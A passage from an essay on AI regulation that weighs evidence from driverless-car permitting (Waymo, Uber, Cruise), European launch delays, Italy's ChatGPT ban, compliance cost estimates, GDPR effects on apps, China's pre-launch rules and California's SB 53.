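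The cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped, as Quartz (2026) noted, so their record is little evidence of how safe they would be on snowy country lanes. Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison with human drivers. Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's cars have now driven almost that far, but by the end of 2025 they had been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In both, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

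Crash statistics can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. Some Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses, many of them in Austin, while children might have been crossing. Nobody was hit, but the behaviour led Waymo to recall the software in more than 3,000 cars in December 2025.

Even so, this is the strongest evidence from any area of AI for the acceptable-harm argument. A city that banned Waymo's cars because they sometimes injure people would probably have more injuries.

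### The rules that applied to Waymo

Waymo built this record under regulation. California requires separate permits for testing with a human behind the wheel, testing without one, and offering the cars to the public. A second state agency has to approve paid rides. Since 2021, the federal government has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and Waymo updates its public safety data on the same schedule. Without the reporting requirement, outsiders would know much less about how safe the cars are.

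Arizona's rules were much lighter than California's, and they worked for Waymo. The company opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, but could not charge for them throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023. California's permits may explain some of the gap, though San Francisco's hills and crowded streets are also harder to drive in. If the permits did cause a delay, part of the harm from it fell on people in San Francisco who were hurt by human drivers in the meantime.

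Arizona's rules worked badly for Uber. In December 2016 California revoked the registration of Uber's test cars because the company refused to get a permit, and Uber moved them to Arizona. In March 2018 one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, while the backup driver watched a video on her phone. Uber stopped its tests and later sold its self-driving business.

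California's power to withdraw permits mattered too. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding information. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal officials. Waymo kept its permits and went on growing. The regulator could treat a careful company differently from a careless one, which neither a ban nor a purely voluntary scheme would have allowed.

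Permits suit driverless cars unusually well, though, because officials know what a car is for and can limit it to one city at first. A general chatbot has no single purpose, and OpenAI can't release it in one city first and measure its harms by counting crashes.

### Measured effects of rules on AI

Opponents of strict regulation usually cite Europe, where some AI products launched later than in the United States. Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States in March 2023 and in the European Union that July. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached Europe nearly three months after its American launch, and Apple's AI features reached European iPhones about five months after American ones. Companies often blamed European law for the delays, but mainly its privacy and competition rules. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect.

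Launch delays are real, but how much users lose depends on what other tools they can use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI, and suggest that one tool may often replace another. If so, a European who used ChatGPT during the four-month wait for Bard lost little. Users would lose far more if a rule delayed every model by four months.

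In the spring of 2023, Italy's privacy regulator made OpenAI block ChatGPT there, which created something close to an experiment. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe. The Italians' output on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Many Italians appear to have got round the block with software that hides a user's location. The study shows that suddenly removing a tool disrupts work, but the effect lasted only days, and few proposed AI rules resemble a ban.

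Estimates of the cost of compliance are mostly forecasts. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system costing €170,000, plus several thousand euros to check that the system met the rules. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, used figures from the study to predict a cost of €31 billion over five years. The researchers replied that the think tank had misread their study, partly by applying the highest estimate to companies that already did much of the required work. Neither side had data from companies complying with the law, which had not yet been passed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so good data may not be available for some time.

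The most worrying measurement concerns an older privacy law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that after the law took effect, about a third of the apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. They estimated that this would eventually reduce the apps' value to users by about a third. The estimate leaves out the value of the privacy people gained, and other changes in the app business may have contributed to the decline. But the study is the best evidence that a broad rule can prevent many small products from existing. It supports exempting small companies, as most proposals for regulating frontier models do, more than it supports leaving the largest ones unregulated.

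China's experience counts against the claim that prior approval stops progress. Its regulators had registered 302 generative AI services under the country's pre-launch rules by the end of 2024, and DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories still produced some of the world's best open-weight models. They might have done better without the rules, but a shortage of advanced chips has probably held them back more.

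The leading companies have kept releasing frontier models under California's SB 53. They already published some of the documents it requires, so the law probably hasn't slowed them much. Nobody has yet tried out the rule that Altman and Amodei disagree about most, which would let a government block a frontier model that fails its tests. The benefits lost under that rule would depend on how long the tests took and how often they blocked a safe model.
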